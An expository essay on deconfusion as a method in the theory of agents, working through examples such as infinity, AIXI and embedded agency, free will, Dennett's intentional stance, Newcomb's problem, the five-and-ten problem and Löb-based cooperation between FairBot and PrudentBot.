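# Deconfusion as a research method in the theory of agents

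## What deconfusion means and what it produces

Deconfusion is conceptual research that aims to let people think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. It comes early, often before anyone can state a precise problem. The word comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI systems safe. The *Deconfusion* page on LessWrong, a community site that hosts much of this discussion, gives the word a narrow sense (a branch of research on AI alignment) and a broad one (the same sort of work in any field). Many of the worked examples come from the theory of agents, where ordinary words such as "agent", "goal", "belief" and "optimization" cause confusion.

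Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, defined deconfusion as making people able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Later writers quote this definition.

His main example is infinity. When he was ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides, which would apparently make 8 equal 0. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were no better off. Suber (1998) recounts in *Infinite Reflections* that Galileo had run into a version of the problem in 1638. Each whole number can be paired with its double (1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on), so there seem to be as many even numbers as even and odd numbers combined.

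A definition of size resolved the confusion. In the late nineteenth century, Georg Cantor counted two collections as equally large when their members pair off one to one. In 1888, the year that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Infinite* gives for the first precise definition of infinity, Richard Dedekind used Galileo's oddity as the definition: a collection is infinite if it pairs off one to one with a part of itself that leaves something out. These definitions answer the child's questions. Adding eight new items to the start of an endless list and moving every old item down eight places leaves the list the same size, so 8 plus infinity is infinity. Infinity minus infinity has no single value because the answer depends on which items are removed. Removing all the whole numbers from the whole numbers leaves nothing, removing only those above eight leaves eight, and removing the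 even ones leaves infinitely many. The step that made 8 equal 0 is therefore invalid.

Soares adds that deconfusion passes from one person to another, which is why his thoughts about infinity were coherent at twenty even though he was a worse mathematician than Cantor. In his account of electromagnetism, Michael Faraday had sound intuitions that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, and James Clerk Maxwell put them into three lines. The history was a little messier, since Maxwell published twenty equations in 1865 and Oliver Heaviside reduced them to the short modern set some twenty years later. The example still illustrates the kind of understanding Soares wants, one that a stranger can pick up from a book.

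### Confusion that does not announce itself

Adam Shimi, a researcher who came to the subject from theoretical computer science, puts the weight on the word "accidentally". In *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion* (2021) he observes that confused people rarely know it. They have a nagging feeling at most, and anyone who can state the confusion crisply has already done part of the work. He lists six forms. Applied to the word "goal", they look roughly like this:

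- Incoherence: someone says that a chess program wants to win, and an hour later that a program can't want anything.
- Too many threads: purposes, habits, instincts and company targets all seem relevant, and no common core appears.
- Switching meanings on oneself: "goal" stands for a pattern in behaviour in one sentence and for something inside the head in the next, and the speaker doesn't notice.
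- Underdeterminacy: intuition is firm about people and stones and gives no verdict on an ant colony.
- Disagreement without a crux: two people argue over whether a thermostat has a goal and never find a fact on which the answer would turn.
- Inadequate language: the available words divide the subject in the wrong places.

Shimi leaves out the everyday confusion of a student who has not yet read the textbook, which the student can resolve by studying it. In 1700, no one could resolve their confusion about infinity this way, because no such book existed.

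It is easy to abuse the label "confused". Soares gives examples of confused remarks from conversations about AI in 1998, including that the economy is already superintelligent and that "we could just unplug it". The second remark is coherent. It may be false, but refuting it takes evidence, and calling it confused skips that step. Soares's example from his own thinking is more convincing. He writes that if someone pressed him to explain "optimization", he would need to be careful to avoid nonsense, and he takes this as a sign that he is still confused about it.

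### Four words and the questions around them

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions and that we are inclined to describe as having goals and beliefs. A person who looks at the sky and takes an umbrella is a clear example. Exactly which systems qualify is still an open question. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) asks how to distinguish having a goal from merely being able to reach it, and how to detect a goal at all.

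A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, so that we can interpret an agent with preferences over outcomes as trying to maximize the expected number. Someone who cares only about money might value four dollars at 4 and ten dollars at 10. Offered a choice between four dollars for certain and a coin flip for ten, that person compares 4 with half of 10 and flips the coin.

A *formalism* is a set of mathematical definitions meant to make an informal idea precise. For example, probability theory is a formalism for "probably". It lets us replace "it will probably rain" with "the chance of rain is 0.7", and it gives rules for combining such numbers.

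The idea of an *embedded agent* comes from Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI. *Embedded Agency* (2019) introduces it through two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees a screen, presses buttons, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is in the same situation as everyone in the real world. She lives inside the world she is trying to change, is smaller than it, and is made of the same stuff. She can reason about and alter herself, and no clean boundary separates what she does from what happens to her.

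Alexei already has a formalism. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that picks its action at step $k$ by the rule

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\, U(q,a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The rule is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program that might be generating the agent's world, and $U$ is the computer that runs it. The last sum is over every program that would output a given string of observations $o$ and rewards $r$ in response to the agent's actions $a$. Each program is weighted by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length, so simpler worlds count for more. The bracket adds up the rewards from now until the final step $m$. The alternating sums and maxima mean that the agent averages over what it might see and assumes it will choose the best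 action at each later step.

The formula makes sense of Alexei and gives no help with Emmy. AIXI considers every computable world, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it can't be a part of any world that it considers. Demski and Garrabrant want an understanding of Emmy as good as the one that AIXI gives them of Alexei, and most of the questions on which researchers have used the method start from that gap:

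- What does it mean to choose the best action, when the agent's own decision is one more fact about the world and only one action will ever happen?
- How can an agent reason well when its head is too small to hold even one complete description of its surroundings?
- How should it assign probabilities to mathematical statements, whose truth logic has already settled? (MIRI's answer, logical induction, is the best-known product of the method.)
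- How can it trust a successor much smarter than itself, or keep its own parts from working at cross purposes?
- What makes a system goal-directed?

Soares adds an example about belief. The chess computer Deep Blue reasoned about a chessboard, and nobody thinks it reasoned about the real world. An ancient hunter-gatherer who believed in forest spirits did reason about the real world, though badly. Both had models that left out nearly everything, and Soares doesn't know why only the hunter-gatherer's was about the real world. He suspects that the question itself is confused.

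### Handles, languages and translations

Soares describes what deconfusion achieves but says little about how to do it. Shimi tries to fill this gap. For him, deconfusion means dissolving a confusion by reducing its subject to "less confused and better understood ideas, with an application in mind". This work produces conceptual tools, and he singles out three.

Deconfusion produces a *handle*, an explanation of the confusing concept in clearer terms, such as Dedekind's definition of the infinite. A handle can be a formula, but Shimi also counts a definition in plain words, a representative list of examples, a computer model, and even a story, since a story specifies some elements of a scenario. He cites two examples from AI research, Alex Turner's mathematical definition of power-seeking in a standard model of step-by-step decisions and Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, a narrative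 of how things could go wrong. The ideal handle is a formal definition with just the right amount left open. Shimi adds that anybody with a little practice can write a formal definition, and that the hard part is arguing that it captures the concept and that no rival definition would pass the same argument.

When researchers repeatedly can't build a handle because the basic terms are missing, they need a new *language*, a set of terms from which to build handles. Shimi's examples are Cartesian Frames and Finite Factored Sets, two mathematical frameworks from MIRI, and *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a non-mathematical paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that divides the alignment problem in a new way. To tell a handle from a language, he asks whether one can use the result directly for the purpose at hand (a handle) or must first use it to clarify something else (a language).

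*Translations* connect the confusing topic to a field that is better understood. Claude Shannon's master's thesis linked electrical switching circuits to Boolean logic, which let engineers use an existing algebra of true and false. The Curry–Howard correspondence similarly links mathematical proofs to computer programs. In 2021, Shimi knew of no translation in AI alignment.

A handle is judged by whether it fits the intuitions people started with and whether it helps the application. A language is judged by the handles people build with it, and a translation by the same tests as a handle. Shimi says that this scheme of three tools had not yet proved useful enough to count as *the* definition of deconfusion. The scheme doesn't require a finished theory, which agrees with MIRI's case as Rice and Manheim (2022) reconstruct it. In their reconstruction, *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs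 as a Useful Path*, an imprecise theory, or none, may be enough if people end up much less confused than they were.

### What it is not

Distillation, the practice closest to deconfusion, means taking ideas that somebody already understands and making them easier for others to learn. By Shimi's rule about textbooks, most of it falls outside deconfusion, but the two can overlap. Olah and Carter (2017) argue in *Research Debt* that good explanations often transform the idea, and that failing to explain something well is often a sign of not understanding it. Shimi grants that a better explanation occasionally clarifies the original concept too. A useful test is whether anyone already had the clear version before the explainer started.

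Problem solving is further from deconfusion. When Steven Byrnes asked Shimi whether any good alignment research was *not* deconfusion, Shimi named every proposed solution to the alignment problem, most work on the inner workings of neural networks, and anything done within an existing framework. He counts Turner's work on defining power-seeking as deconfusion, but considers it ordinary science to use that definition to study which systems seek power.

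Philosophers do something similar under the name "conceptual engineering". Chalmers (2020), in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, defines it as designing, implementing and evaluating concepts, which includes both repairing old concepts and making new ones. Rudolf Carnap's "explication" is a classic case of repair. Shimi accepts that conceptual engineering resembles building handles but keeps a separate word, because he thinks that conceptual engineering leaves out languages and translations, that nobody would call storytelling engineering, and that the philosophers' term carries baggage from their debates. The first reason looks weak, because Chalmers's definition is broad enough to cover a family of new concepts designed together. The difference in purpose is firmer. Conceptual engineers may want to change a word such as "woman" for the sake of social justice, and Chalmers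 counts getting people to adopt the new meaning as part of the job. Deconfusion starts from somebody's inability to think clearly, and Soares said plainly that MIRI's business was research and not outreach.

### Does the work need an application?

Soares and Shimi disagree, at least in what they say, about whether deconfusion needs an application in view. Soares writes that machine learning researchers don't use logical induction, and that "they're not supposed to; the point of these theories is just deconfusion". He was excited because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, and now somebody could. Shimi holds that there is always an application and that it guides the work, because the aim is to find the version of an intuition that helps with some task rather than the essence of a concept.

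Shimi and Soares differ less than they seem to. Shimi counts curiosity as an application, so his requirement that deconfusion have one excludes almost nothing. Soares also has a large application in mind, because he wants people to think clearly about AI before it becomes dangerous. The remaining question of method is whether a specific use should decide between rival definitions.

Shimi had once tried to deconfuse goal-directedness from philosophical intuitions alone, without considering how the concept would be used. In *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness*, two months after his general account, he rejected that approach and showed how applications constrain a definition. Arguments about AI risk often rely on subgoals that serve almost any goal, such as staying switched on or gathering resources. Only goal-directed systems should tend to have these subgoals, so goal-directedness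 must be a necessary condition for them. Theorists also like to treat an agent with a goal as one that acts perfectly in pursuit of that goal, but no real system does, so a good definition has to cover an average chess player who is trying to win. For arguments about training a system that turns out to pursue aims of its own, goal-directedness should be sufficient for the arguments to hold. Finally, a system that does whatever its overseer would approve of should count as less goal-directed than one that simply maximizes a quantity. Shimi writes that by ignoring these constraints, he had wandered into tangents with no way to check whether they mattered.

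MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities*, the essay that closes the series on Alexei and Emmy, makes the opposite case. It argues that a researcher who sees a puzzle only as a means to an end is tempted to rely on shaky premises to reach an answer quickly, while curiosity leads the same researcher to recheck assumptions. The essay also concedes that curiosity is not the ultimate reason for the work.

Both sides offer only the testimony of people who do this research, and Shimi's list gives constraints on a definition of goal-directedness but no definition. His advice seems sound for a word that an argument already relies on, since the argument shows what the word must do. It is less useful for a topic like mathematical uncertainty, where the first achievement was to have any theory at all.

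Whether or not the work has a stated use, it tends to follow a rough order. Researchers first identify the confusion and decide whether to answer the question or dissolve it. They build a toy problem, a small, fully specified situation that isolates one difficulty, and try candidate definitions on test cases and in small computations. If no candidate works, they list the conditions an acceptable theory would have to meet. Sometimes they can prove that no theory meets them all, so at least one condition must be dropped. They then choose between words and mathematics (Shimi has warned against turning to mathematics too early), ask whether the result is an insight or only a clever construction, and decide, usually with little feedback, whether to continue.

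## Finding the confusion, and whether to answer the question or dissolve it

Deconfusion starts with a confusion specific enough to work on. Soares gets one by finding two conflicting intuitions, one that some X is possible and one that X is impossible. Thomas Kwa, who spent a year at MIRI from September 2022 with Soares as a part-time mentor, describes the practice in the dialogue *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). The researcher works through concrete cases and tries to prove theorems until the conflict goes away. This usually means going back and forth between intuitions and cases until the topic is clear enough for theories and testable hypotheses.

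Kwa gives the example of inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer what an agent values from its behaviour. Theorems show that behaviour alone can't settle this. A man who takes the stairs may like exercise or fear lifts, and a utility function that gives every outcome the same number fits whatever he does. Yet anyone who watches him for a week will have a fair idea of his preferences. This conflict raises the useful question of what human observers assume about people that the theorems leave out. Kwa heard that researchers at CHAI, an AI safety centre at Berkeley, had worked from this tension and quickly moved on to theory and experiments. He thinks that inverse reinforcement learning "didn't go anywhere", but he takes the episode as support for the basic idea.

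The hard part is finding the pair. Kwa says he "never got step 1" and doesn't know how Soares does it. The intuitions his teammates shared struck him as either dumb or inscrutable. He felt much more competent at working through the cases, which he regards as basically normal research. His teammate Vivek Hebbar suggests a possible reason, which is that an unformalized problem depends on having a particular intuition, so one person can understand it well enough to work on it but be unable to explain it to anyone else. This is awkward for a method whose results should be easy to communicate.

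In the examples, a general argument, such as a theorem or a law of physics, rules out something that people seem to do in ordinary cases, and a beginner could look for this pattern. Kwa himself suspects that "two intuitions in tension" may be too narrow a description of how such work begins.

### Dissolving a question

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in two 2008 blog posts that the natural response to a conflicting pair, deciding which side is right, is often a mistake. *Dissolving the Question* describes how philosophers tend to handle "Do we have free will?" Some argue for yes or no, more careful ones first define "free will" precisely, and others prove that the notion contradicts itself or has no testable consequences. Yudkowsky objects that even a correct proof doesn't explain why people still feel that they choose freely. Dissolving the question means explaining how a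 mind produces that feeling, in steps that are not themselves confusing.

His companion post, *Righting a Wrong Question*, suggests a trick for questions to which nobody can even imagine an answer: asking why we hold the belief behind the question. "Why do I have free will?" becomes "Why do I think I have free will?" Even if the first question has no answer because there is no such thing as free will, the second must have one, because the belief exists and something caused it.

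The trick doesn't assume that the belief is false. Yudkowsky believes he is wearing socks because he sees them, and he sees them because light bounces off the socks on his feet, so real socks are among the causes of his belief. If a traveller mistakes a desert mirage for a lake, the causes of that belief don't include a lake.

Yudkowsky sets a high standard for the explanation. Someone might say that hunter-gatherers who believed in free will were more optimistic and so had more children. Even if that were true, it would explain only why brains produce the belief, not how they do it.

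### The driver who could have swerved

Kwa's team practised on free will. Asher drives past a cliff and feels able to swerve but doesn't. Yet if the universe is deterministic, so that the past and the laws of physics allow only one future, Asher could not have swerved.

Yudkowsky gave his own solution in *Possibility and Could-ness*, also from 2008. He begins with simple planning programs, which have a starting state, a goal and a list of actions. Such a program works out where each action would lead, marks that state as "reachable", and repeats from there. If it can get from San Jose to San Francisco and from San Francisco to Berkeley, it marks Berkeley as reachable from San Jose without travelling anywhere. Once it has marked the goal as reachable, it has a plan.

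Yudkowsky proposes that human brains do something similar by instinct, and that the mark "reachable" feels from the inside like "I can do that". Asher's brain treats turning the wheel as an available action, works out that it leads over the cliff, and ranks that far below arriving at work, so Asher drives on. Even if this process is completely deterministic, it has to consider the swerve, because it can't reject an action before working out the consequences. "I could swerve" is then true in the sense that swerving was on the list of available actions, even if it is physically impossible that Asher will swerve. People get confused because they hear "the world is deterministic" as "all actions except one are impossible", which clashes with a mental list of several actions.

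John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had independently developed a similar account. *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2002) traces the sensation of freedom to a deterministic mechanism that uses a non-deterministic theory to generate its options. People can observe the stage at which the options are generated, and that stage feels open.

Kwa was unimpressed by the exercise, which he saw as a confusion about the definition of "could" and "not some exciting conflict". He has a point, since no contradiction remains once we separate the two senses, as Yudkowsky does. Yudkowsky also warns about another sense, in which "I could have a heart attack at any time" doesn't mean "whenever I want to". But the planning account explains why an item on a mental list feels like an open possibility in the world, which the ambiguity alone doesn't. Kwa later added that someone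 who stops after giving each intuition its own definition of "could" has lost the tension that might have led them further.

A more serious weakness is that the planning account is a hypothesis about brains, but Yudkowsky supports it with an analogy to software rather than experiments on people. The account also takes the list of basic actions for granted. It doesn't settle whether physics is deterministic, but this matters less than it seems, because a random jerk of the wheel would hardly count as Asher's choice.

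### Does a thermostat want the room warm?

Shimi uses the thermostat as an example of a disagreement without a crux, and both sides have some support. If someone opens a window, the thermostat turns on the boiler and keeps it on until the room is warm again, which is roughly what a person who wanted warmth would do. But it is only a switch attached to a temperature sensor, with no concept of a room.

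The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a fact that could settle it. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what a thing will do:

- The physical stance relies on what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. A cook uses it to predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner.
- The design stance assumes that the thing will work as its makers intended. We can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it.
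- The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly.

For Dennett, having beliefs and desires just means being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in rich detail.

Under Dennett's intentional stance, everything may seem to count as an agent. We could correctly predict that a lectern will stay where it is by treating it as a rational agent whose only desire is to stay there. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would stay put and invented the desire to fit, so the stance gave us no new power to predict. But that reply could also rule out thermostats and people. An engineer who understands the wiring doesn't need to talk about what a thermostat wants, and the philosopher Robert Nozick pointed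 out that Martians with perfect physics might not need such talk to predict us.

Dennett answers that these Martians would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements, all of which have the same effect on the market. Only a description in terms of what the broker wants captures what the movements have in common. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is objective.

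By this standard a thermostat wants a warm room only in a very thin sense. The same device would regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if connected to one, so nothing inside it is about warmth in particular. If we gave it a camera that can spot people shivering, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to shop for fuel, it would suit fewer and fewer other jobs, until its internal states could hardly be about anything except heat in this room. The yes-or-no question becomes how much talk of wanting helps us predict the system and how tightly its organization ties it to one aim. This also suggests a start on Soares's puzzle about Deep Blue. Its calculations would fit any game with the same structure as chess, whereas a hunter-gatherer's beliefs would fit few surroundings besides their own.

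A critic can still say that successful prediction is only evidence of wanting, and that a predictable system might have nothing inside it that counts as wanting. Dennett thinks that rich predictability severely constrains what is inside. That is plausible for people, but it does little to answer the critic about thermostats.

### One box or two

Nozick published the first discussion of Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box containing a thousand dollars. A predictor with a 99% record has already predicted the agent's choice and left. She put a million dollars in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would take both. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses these numbers.

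On average, in dollars, taking only the opaque box is worth

$$0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = 990{,}000$$

and taking both is worth

$$0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives the same figure of 11,000 for an agent who takes both boxes. With these amounts, taking one box has the higher average payoff even with a much less accurate predictor, as long as she is right more than 50.05% of the time.

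The other argument looks at what is already in the boxes:

| | Opaque box is full | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes gives a thousand dollars more than taking only that one. *Evidential decision theory* treats the choice as evidence about what the opaque box contains, so it recommends taking only the opaque box. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the choice can cause, so it recommends taking both.

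Each side has a strong objection to the other. One-boxers point out that people who take both boxes usually leave with a thousand dollars, while people who take one usually leave with a million. Two-boxers reply that the predictor is rewarding irrationality. They can also point to an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. The reasoning that favours taking one box also implies that people there shouldn't smoke, even though giving up cigarettes can't remove the lesion.

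Kwa guesses that work on new decision theories began with two ideas that conflict in Newcomb's problem. Principles that look rational recommend taking both boxes, yet a rational agent shouldn't predictably end up poorer than agents who take only one.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) says that 57 years of debate about Newcomb's problem have produced no consensus because people have failed to think about it concretely. He asks how the predictor makes her predictions. If she uses statistical patterns, such as how people with a certain background tend to choose, then nothing the agent thinks now affects what is in the boxes, and Neal argues for taking both.

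Neal argues that a near-perfect predictor is a different case because she would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. If consciousness depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, as functionalists hold, the simulation would be conscious and couldn't tell itself apart from the real person. Whoever is deliberating might then be the simulation, whose choice determines what goes into the box, so even causal decision theory recommends taking one box. If the simulations are unreliable and the predictor runs several, choosing at random may be best.

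The phrase "right 99% of the time" also leaves out how accurate the predictor is for each choice. Suppose that 99 people in 100 take both boxes and the predictor predicts two boxes for everyone. She is right 99% of the time but wrong about every one-boxer, so they all leave with nothing. Neal discusses Isaac Levi's 1975 argument that this kind of gap makes the solution indeterminate. Neal replies that we can naturally require her to be equally accurate about both groups. This removes the ambiguity but doesn't settle the original dispute.

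Yudkowsky and Soares replace the question "Which act causes the best outcome?" with "Which output of the agent's decision procedure causes the best outcome?" Functional decision theory starts from the second question.

### Dissolved or merely dropped

Working through a confusion sometimes produces a single answer, as with 8 plus infinity. Sometimes several answers are legitimate because the question covers several situations, as with infinity minus infinity or, if Neal is right, Newcomb's problem. Sometimes there is no answer. Dennett thinks that when people deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe, though there is a fact about why there is none. Sometimes the work leads to a better question, as with the thermostat. It is best not to assume any of these outcomes at the start, since someone who assumes that every such dispute is about words will stop as soon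 as they find two definitions.

People also stop asking questions because they are tired of them or because somebody has declared them meaningless, and from the outside this looks the same as success. *Dissolving the Question* offers two checks. Any lingering sense of an unanswered question, or of having fallen for fast talk, means that the work isn't finished. The explanation should also show, step by step, how each of the conflicting intuitions arises. Yudkowsky concedes that although people who really are done know it, some people who feel done are not.

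It helps if other people can check whether a question has been dissolved. One check is whether the account explains why the question felt real. Yudkowsky observes that the two sides arguing over a falling tree that nobody hears expect the same events, and he suggests that their argument still feels real because a mental category like "sound" can go on feeling unsettled after we know every detail it summarizes. A good account should also predict which new cases will puzzle people. The planning account of "could" does this to some extent. It predicts that Asher will feel that he could have swerved but not that he could have flown across the valley, because no available action leads there. The answer "It depends what you mean by 'could'" makes no such prediction. Newcomb's problem hasn't passed either check, since someone can accept every step of Neal's argument about the statistical predictor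 and still feel drawn to the million.

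## Building toy problems

Once researchers have found a confusion, they need a toy problem that keeps the difficulty but is small enough to work through on paper. To find one, Soares asks what researchers still couldn't solve if the task were far simpler. His example, in an essay on how MIRI selects its problems, pairs a Jupiter-sized computer with a single goal, to make as much diamond as possible.

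The diamond example leaves out most of what makes AI hard in practice. Computing power is almost unlimited, and the goal is simple, since diamond is just carbon atoms each bonded to four others and it doesn't matter what the machine takes apart to get the carbon. Soares says that we still don't know how to write the program. AIXI's method of guessing which program generates its world works if a score arrives from outside, as in a video game. But nobody sends the machine a score for diamond, so it has to estimate the amount of diamond from its own model of the world, and AIXI's guesses are opaque programs with no part labelled "carbon atom". The remaining difficulty is building a model that the agent can inspect, and in which "diamond" keeps its meaning after the agent learns that atoms consist of smaller particles.

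### Why theorists allow unlimited computing power

Soares defends the imaginary computer with the history of chess machines. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, and correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, don't follow necessarily from one another.

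In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play chess perfectly by examining every legal sequence of moves to the end of the game. The number of sequences is finite, because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. No real computer could finish the search, and Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion until 1997, after programmers had found several new ideas. But Poe was mistaken because he lacked the idea of searching a tree of moves, and a faster machine wouldn't have given it to him. The Alignment Forum's entry on *unbounded analysis*, the study of programs that would need impossibly large computers, concludes more generally that someone who can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power is confused about what work the solution has to do.

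Assuming unlimited computing power doesn't always help us understand a problem. With unlimited computing power, we could sort a list by trying every possible order, but this would teach us almost nothing about good sorting methods. For embedded agents, the assumption can also remove the problem being studied, since part of the difficulty they face is being smaller than the world. Demski and Garrabrant defend models that nobody could run because they help us understand something that also occurs in models we can run. They concede that the features that make a model impossible to run sometimes make it too unlike the thing it is supposed to explain. The assumption is safest when more computing power wouldn't reduce the difficulty, or would make it worse.

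### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. The difficulty is that the agent is part of the world and knows its own source code, so it may be able to work out what it is going to do. Suppose that it knows it will take the ten. To compare its options, it still has to ask what would happen if it took the five, which it now considers impossible. With ordinary probabilities, the question has no answer:

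$$P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{take five}) = \frac{P(\text{outcome and take five})}{P(\text{take five})} = \frac{0}{0}$$

Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent that relies on logical proofs has a worse problem. Their agent and its world are two short programs that know each other's code:

- The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get $x$, and if I take the ten I get $y$", where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10.
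- If it finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.
- The world pays the agent whatever it takes.

If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the five, though we would expect it to find no such proof and take the ten. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Löb's theorem concerns formal systems that include basic arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Write $\vdash P$ for "the system proves $P$", and $\Box P$ for the statement, inside the system, that a proof of $P$ exists. Löb's theorem is then

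$$\text{if } \vdash (\Box P \to P), \text{ then } \vdash P$$

Löb showed that if a system of arithmetic can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", it can already prove $P$. This is surprising because the quoted statement sounds like harmless confidence in arithmetic, which a sensible system should have about every $P$. For example, if arithmetic could prove it for "2 + 2 = 5", it could also prove that 2 + 2 = 5. This limit is why an agent has difficulty trusting a successor that reasons as it does.

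Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, break the proof into four steps, which work for any statement $P$:

1. Construct a sentence $\Psi$ that means "if $\Psi$ is provable, then $P$ is true". Arithmetic allows this because we can encode sentences and proofs as numbers.
2. Suppose that $\Psi$ has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that $\Psi$ has one. Together, these two facts give $P$. So if $\Psi$ is provable, $P$ is provable.
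3. We assumed that the system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true". Combining this with step 2 gives "if $\Psi$ is provable, then $P$ is true". But that is exactly what $\Psi$ means, so the system has proved $\Psi$.
4. Since $\Psi$ is provable, $P$ is true by step 3, and the system has proved it.

In the five-and-ten problem, let $P$ be "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". Suppose the agent will find a proof of $P$. Since 5 is more than 0, it then takes the five. It gets 5, so the first half of $P$ is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever follows it. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. The agent's proof system can prove this implication, since it has both the agent's program and the world's. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is provable, so the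 agent finds the proof and takes the five.

From the world's code, the agent can prove "if I take the ten, I get 10", and from $P$ it gets "if I take the ten, I get 0". Both statements are true because the agent doesn't take the ten. The mistake is to treat a true "if" statement as a description of what would happen. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. LessWrong's entry on *Spurious Counterfactuals* uses "spurious counterfactual" more broadly, for any unfairly low estimate of an action that is provable only because it is self-fulfilling.

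People don't seem to make this mistake. Someone who knows she will take the ten may find taking the five so hard to imagine that she concludes "I'd have to be blind", but this does no harm because she still takes the ten. The agent makes an equally absurd prediction, but about the better option. How people avoid this is still unknown, and the toy problem isolates that question.

### Programs that read each other's code

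The same theorem has a more helpful use in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 2 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the standard advice is to defect, even though both would do better if both cooperated.

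Now suppose the players are computer programs and each can read the other's code before it moves. In the 1980s, economists noticed that a program could safely cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everyone else. This is fragile, because two such programs written in slightly different ways would defect against each other. Running the opponent's code to see what it does also fails if the opponent does the same, because neither program ever finishes.

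*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) instead uses a program, FairBot, that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it. But when two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on whether it can prove that the other will cooperate, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

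Löb's theorem settles it. Vladimir Slepnev found the argument, and Barasz and colleagues give it for two FairBots whose code may differ. Let $A$ be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and $B$ be "the second cooperates with the first". By the definition of FairBot, arithmetic proves

$$\Box A \to B \quad \text{and} \quad \Box B \to A$$

If "$A$ and $B$" is provable, then $A$ is provable and $B$ is provable. By the two lines above, $B$ and $A$ are then both true. So arithmetic proves

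$$\Box (A \land B) \to (A \land B)$$

where $\land$ means "and". By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves $A \land B$, so both FairBots find the proof they need and cooperate. The argument uses only what the programs do, so it also works if they are in different programming languages. Two FairBots can even use different proof systems, under mild conditions.

FairBot has one weakness. It cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and could have earned more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore define PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove two things, that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. The table gives the payoff to the program at the start of each row:

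| Program | Cooperates if | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | never | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | it proves that the opponent cooperates with it | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | it proves that the opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

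Before cooperating, PrudentBot has to prove that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. When the opponent is another PrudentBot, this means showing that the opponent won't find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. That follows only if arithmetic is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything, and arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. So PrudentBot does this check in a stronger system, arithmetic plus the axiom that arithmetic is consistent. If it used arithmetic alone for this check too, it couldn't cooperate with itself.

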